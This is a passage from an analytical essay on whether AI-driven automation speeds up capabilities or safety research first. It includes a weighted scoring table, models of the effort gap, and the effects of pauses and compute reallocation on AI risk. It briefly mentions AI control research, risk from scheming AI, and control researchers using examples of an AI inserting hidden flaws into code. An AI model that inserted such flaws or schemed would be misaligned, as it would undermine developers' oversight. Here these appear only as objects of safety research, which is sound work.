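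Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores where an early speed-up is more likely. Quality of feedback and low dependence on computing power had the most weight, at 2.5 each. The other factors were reliance on engineering over new insight (1.5), short tasks (1.0), companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), low risk from scheming AI (0.4) and available data (0.2). He based his own scores on a sample of papers and AI-written reports about each area, then averaged them with scores from three chatbots, giving his own more weight.

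| Research area | Field | Feedback | Little need for compute | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets models use tools and work in steps) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and running efficiency | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Generating and selecting data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training (training after the first, general stage) | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
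| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Improvements to pre-training (the first, general stage) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The capabilities areas average 6.4 and the safety areas 5.2, so Wehner expects most capabilities research to speed up first. But safety's advantage on computing power nearly offsets its disadvantage on feedback, and these are the two most heavily weighted factors. Doubling the weight on computing power would bring the averages to 6.0 and 5.9. The ordering depends largely on how much a chip shortage would slow capabilities research, which remains uncertain. Wehner warns that his results are sensitive to the weights.

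One commenter criticised the scores for feedback and task length. As AI systems master longer tasks, the obvious way to test whether a new one is better is to give it work lasting weeks or months, which makes each experiment slow. Capabilities researchers will need quicker substitutes for such tests, while many kinds of safety research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter allowed two exceptions: efficiency research, which keeps the model's capability fixed, and pre-training, which already has a good, quick measure in how well a model predicts text. This is a strong objection to scoring future research by today's conditions. It would narrow safety's disadvantage, but it is less clear that it would put safety ahead.

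Ben West suggested that it also matters whether an area benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. Control researchers can use thousands of unremarkable examples of an AI inserting a hidden flaw into code, but mediocre ideas for pre-training are of little use. Wehner agreed but said this did not affect his conclusion. He also left out how easily people can divide up the work and whether researchers would move between fields. Anthropic's figures are slight evidence against his ordering, since safety's share of compute was higher in AI-driven research than in research overall.

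The scores give the order of automation but not the length of the delay, which matters. Suppose total effort in each field has been doubling every three years, then capabilities research becomes ten times as fast today and safety research does so two years later, with yearly effort otherwise constant. After two years, total capabilities effort has doubled about 2.5 times and total safety effort about 0.5 times. The gap of 1.9 doublings shrinks to 0.8 after four years and 0.3 after ten. In the logarithmic model, a delay in automating safety is therefore a temporary problem, but the gap is widest just as capabilities are advancing fastest.

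### What slowing capabilities does

In the two-field model, a slowdown that reduces effort in both fields by the same proportion doesn't improve safety at any given level of capability. Systems reach each level later, but safety research is no further along when they do. A slowdown helps only if safety effort falls by a smaller proportion than capabilities effort. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* similarly describes the aim as making safety progress either outpace or restrain capabilities progress.

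In Gan's model, cutting capabilities effort slows progress less than proportionally. In the main case, halving the share of compute for capabilities research reduces the pace to 71 percent of what it was. An 18-month takeoff would then last a little over 25 months if total compute stayed fixed, but only about 22 if it doubled every six months, because growth in compute soon makes up for the lower share. At that rate of growth, the extra four months are worth 0.7 doublings of safety effort.

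The company would gain more by giving the freed compute to safety. If it cut capabilities research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute and raised safety research from 5 to 30 percent, total safety effort would be another 2.5 doublings higher by the end of the takeoff, assuming effort is proportional to compute.

A full pause in capabilities research can also let safety research continue. If safety effort has been doubling every six months and keeps doing so, a six-month pause adds one doubling of cumulative safety effort, as much as having had twice the safety share from the start. That growth may not last, because part of it comes from improvements in AI systems that do research, which a pause would stop. If yearly safety effort stayed constant during the pause, the loss would be small over six months, which would add about 0.8 doublings instead of 1, but large over two years, which would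 add 1.9 instead of 4.

Moving everyone to safety would have a much larger effect. If safety's share of the effort rose from 5 percent to 100 percent for one month, total safety research would grow by 1.7 doublings, compared with 0.16 in a month at the usual share. This is an upper limit because it assumes that capabilities researchers are just as good at safety research and that twenty times as many people and agents would not get in one another's way.

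*Against racing to AGI* makes the corresponding case against competition, arguing that it leaves less time for safety research with the systems available at each level of capability. It adds that much safety research evaluates risks, and that racing makes these evaluations less valuable because a company that will not stop can do much less with a warning.

Slowing down also prolongs some risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes "state hazard", the monthly danger of having a system of a given capability in use, from "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause postpones the step hazard and gives researchers time to reduce it, but it exposes people to the state hazard for longer.

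Suppose the state hazard is 1 percent a month, each doubling of safety effort halves both hazards, and effort doubles every six months. A one-year pause then adds about 6.5 percentage points of state hazard and cuts the hazard after it by three-quarters. The pause lowers the total risk if that later hazard would otherwise have totaled more than about 9 percent. If safety effort took a year to double, the threshold would be about 17 percent.

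Growth economics offers a separate argument for speed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that in some scenarios of Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth raises the danger each year but reduces the number of dangerous years, because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend far more on safety. For AI, that argument works only if companies or governments raise the share of resources they devote to safety as systems improve. If that share stays constant, faster progress brings dangerous systems sooner, with no more safety research done by the time they arrive.
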